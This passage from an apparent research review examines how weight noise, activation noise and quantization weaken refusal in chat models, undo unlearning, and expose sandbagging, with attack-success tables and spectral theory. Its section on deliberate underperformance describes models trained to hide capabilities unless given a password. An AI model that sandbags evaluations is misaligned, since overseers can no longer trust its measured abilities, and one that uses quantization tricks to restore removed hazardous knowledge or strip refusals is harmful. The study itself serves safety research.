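Replies inside the basin still varied in wording. When Chen and colleagues asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B to help hack a government database, all the published replies were refusals, but one declined "that request" without naming it and another offered other information instead. The team observed such changes even when the model always chose the most likely token, and they argue that the basin preserves meaning and is more than a side effect of unchanged token rankings.

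Some rankings must have changed, but the original reply and five of the noisy ones all open with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with". A wide margin at the opening and narrow margins between alternative phrasings later would produce this pattern, so the examples can be explained without a separate mechanism that protects meaning.

Chen and colleagues found basins along some fine-tuning directions as well as random ones. But when they searched for the most damaging direction of the same length, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step.

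### Attack success at each noise level

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They judged the replies with HarmBench's own classifier, with Llama Guard 3, and by checking whether the reply began with a refusal phrase. Task accuracy is an average over 11 standard tests. Activation noise is measured relative to the standard deviation of the activations.

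| Perturbation | Perplexity | Task accuracy | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, 0.05 | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
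| Activation noise, 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activation noise, 0.12 | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

The paper gives no unit for σ. It can't be the raw standard deviation, because noise of 0.006 was enough to destroy coding ability in Chen and colleagues' tests. The scale may also vary within the paper, since two sets of results for nearly identical versions of Qwen2-7B give perplexities of 22.5 and 12.4 at σ = 2. The weight-noise levels therefore can't be compared with those in other studies.

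Attack success rises even at the lowest noise level, and task accuracy falls with it. Activation noise of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10 raised attack success by 3.5, 9.7 and 15.0 points, as measured by the HarmBench classifier. These increases are almost exactly proportional to the square of the noise.

The margin model can explain the square. Although the number of refusals that flip grows in proportion to small noise, some replies that complied before become refusals, and these changes cancel to first order. If ρ′ is the slope of the density of margins at zero, counting all prompts, the net rise in attack success is approximately

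η²ρ′/2

where η is the standard deviation of the noise in the margin. Attenuation also grows with the square of the noise. But the original model's rates imply a test of about 300 requests, so each rate has a standard error of about two points, and the data do not exclude other smooth curves.

The judges give different results when the noise exceeds 0.10. Going from 0.10 to 0.12 raised the rate from 37% to 63% according to Llama Guard 3, which looks like the start of a collapse, but the rate fell slightly according to the HarmBench classifier. Qwen2-7B with 4-bit weights and activations shows why this can happen. Its perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232, so its text was probably unintelligible. The refusal-phrase test counted 100% of its replies as successful attacks and Llama Guard 3 counted 72%, but the HarmBench classifier counted none.

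Garbled text also complicates the safety basin result, because Peng and colleagues measured safety by counting refusal phrases. They confirmed the basin's shape with Llama Guard 2, but an older version of that classifier may also mistake nonsense for harm. Llama-2 complied fluently at −0.25, so garbled text doesn't explain the whole drop in safety. Beyond about 0.4, however, where perplexity rises, much of the apparent attack success could be nonsense.

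General damage to a model does not fully determine how much it stops refusing. Llama-3 with 4-bit weights had lower perplexity than the copy with the weakest weight noise, and about the same task accuracy, but all three judges found it less safe. In Qwen2-7B, 4-bit weights left attack success unchanged or slightly lower. Activation noise of 0.15 cut Qwen2's task accuracy from 68% to 57%, but its HarmBench rate rose only from 29.7% to 33.9%. These experiments did not match the size of the rounding error to that of the random noise, so they are not a proper comparison of the two.

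### Training for tolerance to noise

More safety training does not necessarily make refusal more tolerant of noise. Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that adding Gaussian noise to activations raised harmful output by up to 27%, and that deeper safety training gave no added protection. The training result agrees with part of Liu and colleagues' data. The 27% figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show whether harmful output rose gradually or suddenly.

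Liu and colleagues first gave Llama-3 another 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then tried 10 steps of zeroth-order refinement, which estimates how to change the weights θ by comparing the loss f, a measure of the model's error on safety examples, at two nearby points:

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)]/(2β) · v

Here v is a random direction and β a small step size. On average, following this estimate lowers the loss over a neighbourhood of the current weights instead of only at those weights. A targeted version changed only the four layers whose perturbation damaged safety most. The table shows attack success as measured by the HarmBench classifier.

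| Perturbation | Original | After safety training | After refinement of all layers | After targeted refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, 0.08 | 20.3% | 15.3% | 14.4% | 13.7% |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% |

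Safety training made the model safer at every noise level but hardly reduced the effect of the noise. Activation noise of 0.10 added 15.0 points before the training and 14.4 points after it. Weight noise added 6.0 points before and 5.3 after. The training helped much more with 4-bit weights, cutting the increase from 10.3 points to 2.3.

Refinement mostly lowered the rate by a further one or two points, which is within the sampling error of a single rate. The largest drop was with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, where targeted refinement lowered the rate for 4-bit weights and activations from 25.0% to 17.7%. On average across the three judges, ten steps of refinement helped more than ten extra steps of ordinary training, so longer training does not explain the benefit.

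But the gains don't match the method's rationale very well. Refinement works by randomly perturbing the weights, yet refining all layers had no effect on attack success at σ = 2 according to any of the judges. Its clearest benefit was against 4-bit rounding. Perplexity moved by only 0.0002, so refinement may have changed the model too little to affect its tolerance to larger noise.

Chen and colleagues obtained a larger effect by adding weight noise throughout pretraining. They trained a small GPT-2 model (127 million parameters) with and without noise of σ = 0.01. At a test noise of σ = 0.035, the loss rose from 3.05 to 7.41 in the ordinary model but only from 3.11 to 3.52 in the noise-trained one. Developers can therefore widen a basin considerably while making initial performance only slightly worse. The experiment measured only text prediction, so whether the same training would protect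 refusal is unknown.

### Deliberate underperformance

Noise can also remove trained sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test that hides a model's capabilities. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added noise to all the weights of sandbagging and ordinary models, raising σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They repeated each sweep with five draws of noise and divided the highest accuracy by the accuracy without noise.

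This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.07 for ordinary models and between 1.2 and 10.3 for models prompted to do badly. The team also tested a Mistral 7B model trained to underperform unless given a password. Noise raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects to 2.7 times the original level.

Noise disrupts these models' deliberate underperformance before it destroys their knowledge, so accuracy first rises and then collapses as the noise grows. This is cleaner evidence of selective loss than the refusal experiments provide, because nonsense does not count as a correct answer. Guessing could account for some of the gain, though. With four options, a model that deliberately gets 10% right would score about 25% by answering at random.

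Tice and colleagues used several draws because some produced no improvement. A shared offset would explain this, because its sign varies between draws. A BBP threshold, by contrast, should lie at nearly the same noise level for every draw. But the ratios use only the best result from each set of sweeps, so they do not show how steeply the behaviour failed or how much the failure points varied.

### Can these curves reveal a recovery threshold?

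The location of a collapse is weak evidence of a BBP transition. The earlier estimates from Altaf's data put the BBP threshold for the top direction of the alignment update at a relative weight noise of about 0.05 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.29 in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in OLMo 2 1B. Llama-2's failure at −0.25 falls within this range, but the range is so wide that almost any basin edge would. The estimates are also for other models and may not describe the direction that carries refusal.

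Model size gives a slightly better test. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-parameter version, and Chen and colleagues found that the basins of Qwen2.5-32B were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7B model. If a signal keeps the same share of a matrix's energy and the typical weight size stays the same, its BBP threshold rises with the square root of the matrix's width. The 32B Qwen model has a width of 5,120 and the 7B model has a width of 3,584, so the threshold should be only about 20% higher in the larger model. Wider margins could account for the rest of the difference in basin width, as they did in Shewale and colleagues' larger reward models, but nobody has measured refusal margins across these basins.

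A direct test would add noise to one model in small steps and measure each copy's replies, its refusal margins, and the overlap of its alignment update's leading directions with the originals. Repeating this with many draws of the noise would separate a threshold common to all draws from offsets that differ between them. If refusals continued after the overlap had reached zero, or stopped while it was still high, the BBP threshold could not determine them. The published experiments recorded replies but did not measure the overlap in the same copies.

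## When quantization error behaves like random noise

The Gaussian noise in these experiments was independent of the weights, whereas the weights and the quantization method together determine rounding error exactly. Rounding error can still behave like random noise if the weights fall at effectively random positions between the grid points.

### The textbook model

Suppose that a quantizer rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ. The error e then lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If the weights spread smoothly over many steps, all errors in this range are about equally likely. Their mean is zero and their variance is

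(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12, with e running from −Δ/2 to Δ/2

The weights don't need to spread over many quantization steps for the formula to be accurate. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, it is accurate to within 1% at a step size of Δ = 2σ, but at Δ = 3σ the true variance is about 14% lower than the predicted value.

In a group of 64 Gaussian weights, the largest magnitude is typically about 2.6σ. If a 4-bit grid with levels from −7 to 7 assigns its top level to that weight, the step is 0.37σ and the error has a standard deviation of 0.107σ. With 8 bits and levels from −127 to 127, the standard deviation is 0.006σ. Varshney measured the same relative errors in Qwen, so the textbook model predicts the size of the error well.

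### How an update smaller than one step survives

Rounding the ten weights 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, ..., 0.95 to whole numbers gives five 0s and five 1s, for a total of 5. If we add 0.1 to each weight before rounding, only one rounded value changes, because 0.45 becomes 0.55, which rounds to 1 instead of 0. Rounding removes the update from the other nine weights, but the rounded total still rises from 5 to 6, exactly as much as the true total.

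Engineers use the same effect when they add noise, called dither, to a signal before rounding it. Here the original weights act as the dither. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) states the general result, which dates from the 1960s. If a weight's position within its rounding step is random, a change δ smaller than the step size Δ pushes it across a rounding boundary with probability |δ|/Δ, and the rounded value then jumps by Δ. The rounded value therefore changes by exactly δ on average, with variance Δ|δ| − δ².

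This is enough for PCA to recover a very small update. Suppose that a rank-one update to a square matrix of width 4,096 moves every weight up or down by 1% of the quantization step Δ. About 99% of the weights still round to the same value as before, but the update has a singular value of 41Δ. The table shows how well PCA recovers the update's direction, depending on what the observer subtracts from the quantized matrix.

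| Matrix subtracted | Noise per entry | BBP threshold | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, unrounded | 0.29Δ | 18.5Δ | 0.80 |
| Original weights, rounded the same way | 0.10Δ | 6.4Δ | 0.98 |

Subtracting the rounded original works better because the two rounding errors largely cancel.

Rounding erases the update if the weights do not act as dither. If all ten weights in the small example lay between −0.2 and 0.2, they would round to 0 both before and after adding 0.1. Weights that already lie on the grid, like those Yu and colleagues started from, have the same problem.

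### Rounding a spiked matrix entry by entry

The dither argument also applies to someone searching for a spike with only the rounded matrix. In an n × n matrix whose entries are Gaussian noise z with standard deviation 1, a spike of strength θ changes a typical entry by θ/√n. A function f, such as rounding, then acts on each entry separately.

One-bit rounding keeps only the sign of each entry. At n = 4,096, a spike with θ = 1.5 shifts a typical entry by 0.023 standard deviations, which changes the chance of a positive sign from 50% to 50.9% or 49.1%. You can learn almost nothing about the spike from a single sign, but the spike shifts the odds in one consistent pattern across almost 17 million signs.

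Feldman (2023), in *Spectral Properties of Elementwise-Transformed Spiked Matrices*, proved that such a matrix behaves like an ordinary spiked matrix when n is large:

f(noise + signal) ≈ a₁ · signal + f(noise)

Here a₁ is the average of z·f(z), and f(z) must average zero. The number a₁ is the rate at which the average output rises with the signal. This rate is well defined even if f jumps, because the noise smooths out the jumps. The new noise, f(noise), has standard deviation ‖f‖, the square root of the average of f(z)². Dividing by it gives the effective signal strength:

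θ′ = τθ, with τ = a₁/‖f‖

All the earlier formulas then hold with θ′ in place of θ, so the threshold for a square matrix is θ = 1/τ.

For the sign function, ‖f‖ is 1 and a₁ is the mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. One-bit rounding therefore raises the threshold by about 25%. For finer grids whose scale minimises the squared error, τ² = 1 − D, where D is the variance of the rounding error divided by the original variance. The table gives the results for the best evenly spaced grids.

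| Bits | D | τ | Threshold | Overlap at θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.994 | 1.006 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.981 | 1.019 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.939 | 1.065 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.798 | 1.253 | 0.30 |

A well-chosen 4-bit grid thus raises the threshold by only 0.6%. The textbook model, which treats the error as independent noise with variance D, predicts the same increase from the factor √(1 + D). At one bit, it predicts an increase of 17%, but the actual increase is 25% because the error is too strongly correlated with the weights to be treated as independent.

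These percentages treat the original weights as noise, so they apply only to someone who has never seen those weights. If someone can subtract the original weights, the only noise left is rounding error, and the earlier estimates put the threshold about nine times lower. The 0.6% increase in the higher threshold therefore does not show that 4-bit rounding is harmless to a small update.

### Other kinds of noise and signal

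Guionnet, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Non-Linear Wigner Spiked Models*, proved a similar equivalence and also covered matrices in which some blocks are noisier than others. They emphasise that the result depends on the noise distribution. Rounding can even help when the noise is Laplace, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The best function, −p′/p, is then proportional to the sign function, so one-bit rounding lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.71.

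A function that discards the sign of each entry makes the spike much harder to recover. If f(z) = |z| and the noise is Gaussian, a₁ is zero and the spike must be stronger by a factor that grows as n^(1/4), which is 8 at n = 4,096. PCA then recovers the squares of the spike's entries, without their signs. Ordinary rounding avoids this problem because the larger of two weights never gets the smaller rounded value.

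Both theorems require the signal to be spread over many entries. If the spike with θ = 1.5 were concentrated in a single entry, that entry would be 96 standard deviations above the noise at n = 4,096, but one-bit rounding would reduce it to +1, the same value as every other positive entry.

Rounding can also create outliers that contain no signal. In *Sparse Quantized Spectral Clustering*, Liao, Couillet and Mahoney (2020) studied a matrix of similarities between data points from two classes, and rounded the similarities instead of the data. Some asymmetric rounding functions produced outliers even when the data had no classes. For functions symmetric about zero, they found a threshold that depends on 1/τ². This ratio is 1.57 for the sign function, 1.24 for a quantizer that sets the 46% of entries smallest in magnitude to zero and keeps only the signs of the rest, and close to 1 for finer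 grids.

Rounding error that does not average to zero is a simpler way for a weight matrix to acquire a false outlier. At width 4,096, an average error of 0.5% of a quantization step adds a constant matrix strong enough to pass the BBP threshold.

### Where real quantizers depart from random noise

The calculations so far used the same grid for every weight, but real quantizers scale each group separately, usually to its largest weight. If one weight in a group of 64 is ten times the usual maximum, the step rises to 3.7σ and about 94% of the other weights round to zero. The error on each of these is exactly minus the weight, so error and weight are perfectly anticorrelated rather than independent, and quantization erases small updates to most of them.

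Such groups also make the noise uneven. If they fill 1% of the rows in a square matrix of width 4,096, the errors in those rows produce about 41 singular values roughly four times as large as the bulk edge for the remaining rows. A spike elsewhere in the matrix could exceed its own threshold and still produce a smaller singular value than any of these.

Some quantizers reduce the problem by transforming the weights first. They replace Wx with (WT)(T⁻¹x), which leaves the output unchanged before rounding (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*). QuaRot and SpinQuant use rotations for T. A rotation can spread an outlier over many coordinates, which should bring the error closer to the random model.

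Calibration has the opposite effect. GPTQ, a widely used method, chooses rounded weights that keep a layer's outputs accurate on sample texts, even if this makes the weights less accurate. It rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors made so far. For example, weights of 0.3 and 0.4 both become 0 when rounded to the nearest integer. If their inputs are always equal in the sample texts, GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, raises the second to 0.7 to compensate, and then rounds it to 1.

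| Inputs | Exact output | Nearest rounding | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (as in the sample texts) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and −1 | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |

Compensation reduces the output error from 0.7 to 0.3 on familiar inputs but raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 on unfamiliar ones. The sample texts are often general material such as Wikipedia articles, so the error on harmful requests could be larger than the average error. AWQ scales up the weights that multiply the largest activations before rounding and reverses the scaling afterwards, which makes the error smaller in some columns than in others.

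If one activation coordinate is far larger than the others on every prompt, the same column of E always dominates the output error. All prompts then receive nearly the same offset, as in the earlier calculation with a shared mean activation. LLM.int8() avoids much of this shared offset by handling such outlier features at higher precision.

Because of these dependencies, a larger error can do less damage. When Yu and colleagues chose scales that preserved the sign of as many weight changes as possible, the norm of the rounding error was 38% larger than with the default scales, but the share of signs preserved rose from 55% to 77%. The fine-tuned model's style score rose from 1.08 to 1.72, about the same as before quantization, whereas a pure noise model would have predicted a lower score.

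### Unlearning undone by quantization

The clearest example of rounding that reverses a small update comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the four methods that also trained the model to keep its other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. This rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization.

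One method, for example, cut a model's score for reproducing the news articles word for word from 58.4 to 0.3. Rounding to 4 bits raised it to 33.2, close to the original model's 34.2 at 4 bits. At 8 bits the score was 0.1. GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results to simple 4-bit rounding.

Recovery varies between unlearning methods. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization raised one score for remembered material by 29.6 points after unlearning with SimNPO but lowered it by 5.4 points after unlearning with RMU.

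Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to small weight updates. Unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to protect other abilities, so quantization rounds most weights to the same values as before unlearning. If this explanation is right, a change must exceed the quantization step size to survive.

This explanation is incomplete because, by the dither argument, an update can survive in aggregate even if almost every rounded weight stays the same. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that at least 99.94% of weights stayed in the same 4-bit bin after unlearning. But the average change was only 0.011% of the quantization step, so about 99.99% of weights would stay in the same bin even if the update survived. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) counts only edits of at least half a step as surviving, but many smaller edits can also cross a rounding boundary.

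Yuan and Yuan found a more specific cause in the training software. The code that Zhang and colleagues used stores weights in bf16, as in Altaf's first experiments, and rounds them to the nearest available value after every training step. Each step changes a weight by only about 0.00001, so rounding almost always returns weights larger than about 0.004 to their previous values. The update is therefore concentrated in the weights closest to zero, which are poor dither for a coarse grid. In a group whose largest weight is 0.05, the 4-bit format FP4 maps every weight smaller than 0.0043 to within 0.0003 of zero, whether or not training has changed it. An 8-bit grid for the same group has a spacing of about 0.0004, so weights below 0.004 spread over about twenty intervals and the update survives.

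To test this explanation, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the software stored the weights. One version used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average is correct. Another kept the weights in 32 bits. Yuan and Yuan stopped training early so that all the models still retained some of the news articles. The table shows the score for word-for-word recall before and after FP4 quantization, averaged over three runs.

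| Storage during training | Weights changed | Share of changed weights near zero | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, nearest value | 17% | 99.8% | 9.1 | 34.0 |
| bf16, stochastic rounding | 77% | 22% | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| 32 bits | 71% | 24% | 12.7 | 14.8 |

The 32-bit updates were only 25% larger than those with nearest rounding, so size is unlikely to explain most of the difference. In a second experiment, Yuan and Yuan tested location more directly by training a 1-billion-parameter model entirely in 32 bits but allowing only about 9% of its weights to change. When these were the weights nearest zero, FP4 restored 26.2 points of the forgotten knowledge. With the same number of random or large weights, it restored none.

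In a 7-billion-parameter model, however, restricting training to weights near zero reproduced only part of the recovery under FP4 (a score of 8, compared with about 30 for the full effect). Yuan and Yuan conclude that the size of the update matters as well as its location. This fits Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy of training only the most relevant parts of the model at a higher learning rate. It prevented most of the recovery but sometimes damaged other abilities.

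Group size also matters, because a larger group usually has a larger maximum and therefore a wider interval around zero. In one model trained with nearest rounding, GPTQ with groups of 64 to 256 changed the recall score by between −1.4 and +2.1 points, while a single scale for each row raised it by 10.1 points. Zhang and colleagues did not report their group sizes, so their GPTQ and AWQ results are hard to compare with these.

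The same mechanism can affect refusal. In a smaller test, Yuan and Yuan trained Qwen2.5 to give standard refusals, and storing the weights in bf16 again made the training fragile under FP4. How well refusal survives quantization may therefore depend on how developers stored the weights during safety training, as well as on the number of bits per weight in the quantized model.

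## What quantization does to refusal in tested models

Audits of quantized chat models have produced conflicting results on how much refusal changes and in which direction. They used different models, quantizers and judges, which explains some of the conflict. Kaya's experiments suggest a more basic reason: each quantized copy has its own rounding error, which can increase or decrease refusal.

### Audits with conflicting results

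*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The quantized copies used 4-bit AWQ, 4-bit GPTQ or the formats of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The number in a llama.cpp format's name gives the approximate bits per weight. The language model Gemma 3 12B judged whether replies to harmful requests were refusals.

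| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 |

The number of bits can't explain this pattern, since some 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies changed far more than any 2-bit copy. The measured change also depends on how refusals are judged. With a classifier that looks for about 15 refusal patterns, described in Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, the largest loss was 68 points. For one Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, the refusal rates from the classifier and the Gemma judge differed by 65 points. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of 11,470 labels.

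In nine quantized copies, refusal fell by at least 10 points while the quality of ordinary text stayed within two points of the original or improved. The two copies with the largest drops in refusal, both of Llama 3.2 1B, scored more than 8 points higher on text quality than the original. Rounding alone is unlikely to improve a model that much. The AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in different software from the llama.cpp copies, so a difference such as prompt formatting may have contributed to both the lower refusal and the higher text quality.

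*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) found that the safest quantizer depends on the model. The study tested two chat models on 1,067 sensitive questions and used Gemma 2 27B as the judge, which agreed with human labels 92% of the time. Among the quantizers, QUIK keeps the most important values at higher precision, while QUIP# and AQLM round several weights together.

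| Version | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| Abliterated, not quantized | 63.3% | not tested |

QUIK left Llama's safety intact but damaged Mistral's more than the other two 4-bit methods did. Even the least safe 2-bit copy of Llama was much safer than the abliterated model. A revised version of the study covers 66 quantized variants and finds no method that is consistently the safest.

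*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most alarming figures, from tests of the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at 8 and 4 bits, with GPT-4 and the HarmBench classifier as judges. Under an attack that varies how the model samples its tokens, the original Llama fulfilled 25.1% of harmful requests and the 4-bit AWQ copy fulfilled 42.4%, so quantization added about 17 points. The original fulfilled 0.3% without the attack, so comparing that figure with 42.4% would overstate the effect of quantization.

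The 8-bit AWQ copy fulfilled 39.1% under those settings, up 14 points. Rounding error at 8 bits is about one-seventeenth as large as at 4 bits, so an effect proportional to the error would have been about one point. Something other than the size of the rounding error probably contributed to the increase.

The other three methods in the study also fine-tune the model. One of them, QLoRA, trains an adapter on top of quantized weights. After training on ordinary conversations, Llama's attack success rate was 42.3% at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. Since the number of bits made little difference, the training probably caused most of the loss of refusal. When the training data consisted of ten harmful examples, the three methods produced rates of 71% to 85% at 4 bits.

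### Separating a shift from unstable replies

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to separate the effect of rounding from these other differences. Each quantized copy answered the same prompts as its original, always choosing the most likely token and stopping after 128 tokens. A larger Qwen model classified each reply by whether it complied with the prompt.

The two main tests were a forced start and a free start. The forced start used the compliant openings and 562 harmful requests described earlier, with eight forced tokens. In the free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and generated its own openings.

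Kaya first measured how often the labels change when the model is essentially unchanged. Running the same weights twice gave identical text. An 8-bit copy, which predicts ordinary text almost as well as the original, gave the same forced-start reply as the original for only 8% of prompts in Qwen2.5, 35% in Llama and 7% in Qwen3. The judge's label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, respectively. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so the overall rates moved by about one percentage point at most.

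A changed reply is therefore not evidence of weaker refusal, so Kaya tested whether the labels changed more often in one direction than the other. In 4-bit Qwen2.5 with a forced start, for example, 68 replies became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful, a net shift of 35 of 562 prompts, or 6.2 percentage points. If quantization had only made the labels less stable, the split should have been close to even.

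| Model | 8 bits, forced start | 4 bits, forced start | 4 bits, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Positive numbers are percentage-point increases in compliance. Only the +6.2 for Qwen2.5 and the −10.3 for Llama were significant after correction for multiple tests.

### More compliance in one model, less in another

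In the forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5 produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). With human labels, the increase was 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4).

The interval is wide because Kaya, the only human labeler, labeled only a sample of 50 pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label. Kaya also labeled all 101 pairs in which the judge's labels differed. In 34 of those 101 pairs, only the 4-bit reply was harmful, and in 9 only the original model's was, which contributes 4.4 points to the shift. The other 15 points come from the sample of 50. Half of that sample represents the 393 pairs in which the judge labeled both replies harmless, so a single pair there in which Kaya labeled only one reply harmful can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The human labels support the direction of the shift but leave its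 size very uncertain.

The 128-token limit adds uncertainty because it cut off 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5 replies, often just as the model was starting to comply. The judge usually counted a reply as compliant only if it contained the harmful content, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly started to provide it. On a subset of 150 prompts, the shift in the judge's labels was 4.0 points at 128 tokens and 6.0 points at 384, so the limit probably didn't create the effect.

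Llama's compliance changed in the opposite direction, falling from 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts before quantization to 34.8% after, with a 95% interval for the change of −14.0 to −6.2 percentage points. The drop was the same size with the longer limit. On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests, the 4-bit copy's compliance rate was 5.0 points lower.

This did not make Llama better at recognising harm. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. The shift nearly disappeared when Kaya made Llama open its replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", so the effect seems to depend on how Llama opens its replies.

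The results for Qwen3 are less clear, and a small shift towards compliance remains possible. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit copy complied 10.0 percentage points more often, but the increase was only 3.8 points on the 400 new prompts. The copy also complied 3.8 points more often on SORRY-Bench and refused harmless prompts in jailbreak style 8.6 points less often.

Loss of general ability does not explain these differences. The 4-bit format MXFP4 harmed text prediction more than any other format did, but changed Qwen2.5's forced-start behaviour by only −0.7 points. Llama lost less predictive ability at 4 bits than either Qwen model but had the largest shift.

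### Mirrored, shuffled, Gaussian and scaled errors

To test whether any perturbation as large as 4-bit rounding has the same effect, Kaya built unquantized models by adding altered versions of the rounding error E to the original weights W. The table shows the shifts for the two models whose behaviour had changed, with one number per random draw.

| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
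|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored error, W − E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian error | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error, W + E/2 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error, W + 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |

W + E has the same weights as the quantized model, up to 16-bit precision. It reproduced both shifts to within 1.4 points, so the shifts come from the rounded weights rather than the software that runs the model.

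The mirrored error has the same size as the real one but the opposite sign, and in both models the shift changed sign too. Neither mirrored result differs clearly from zero, but both differ clearly from the result for the real error.

Shuffling rearranges the errors within each row and group of 64 weights, which keeps their values but destroys their pattern. The Gaussian versions replace the errors with random numbers, scaled to keep each row's total error the same. The six random draws averaged +0.4 points in Qwen2.5 and −1.1 in Llama, both consistent with zero. So neither model has a general tendency to shift in the direction that real rounding pushed it.

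Individual draws did have effects, though, ranging in Llama from −7.3 to +6.5 points with a standard deviation of 5.0. The shift from the real rounding error, −10.3 points, is 1.8 standard deviations from their average, which is not very unusual. In Qwen2.5 the standard deviation was 2.1 points, and the real shift is 2.8 standard deviations from the average. Kaya's intervals for the difference between real and random errors account for the choice of prompts but not for the variation between possible draws. With only six draws, it is uncertain whether rounding error affects refusal more than random errors of the same size typically do. Either way, the direction of its effect depends on its pattern and sign.

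For Llama, all three shuffled draws changed the result in the same direction as the real quantization error. They averaged −4.8 points, compared with +2.5 for the Gaussian draws. This may be chance, but shuffling preserves the average error of each group, so part of the original effect on the output survives if the inputs to a group tend to have similar values.

Across the mirrored, half, full and double errors, compliance changed nearly in proportion to the error. It rose by 4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5 and fell by 7.2 in Llama. Even half the real error changed Llama's compliance by −5.8 points (95% interval −9.2 to −2.2).

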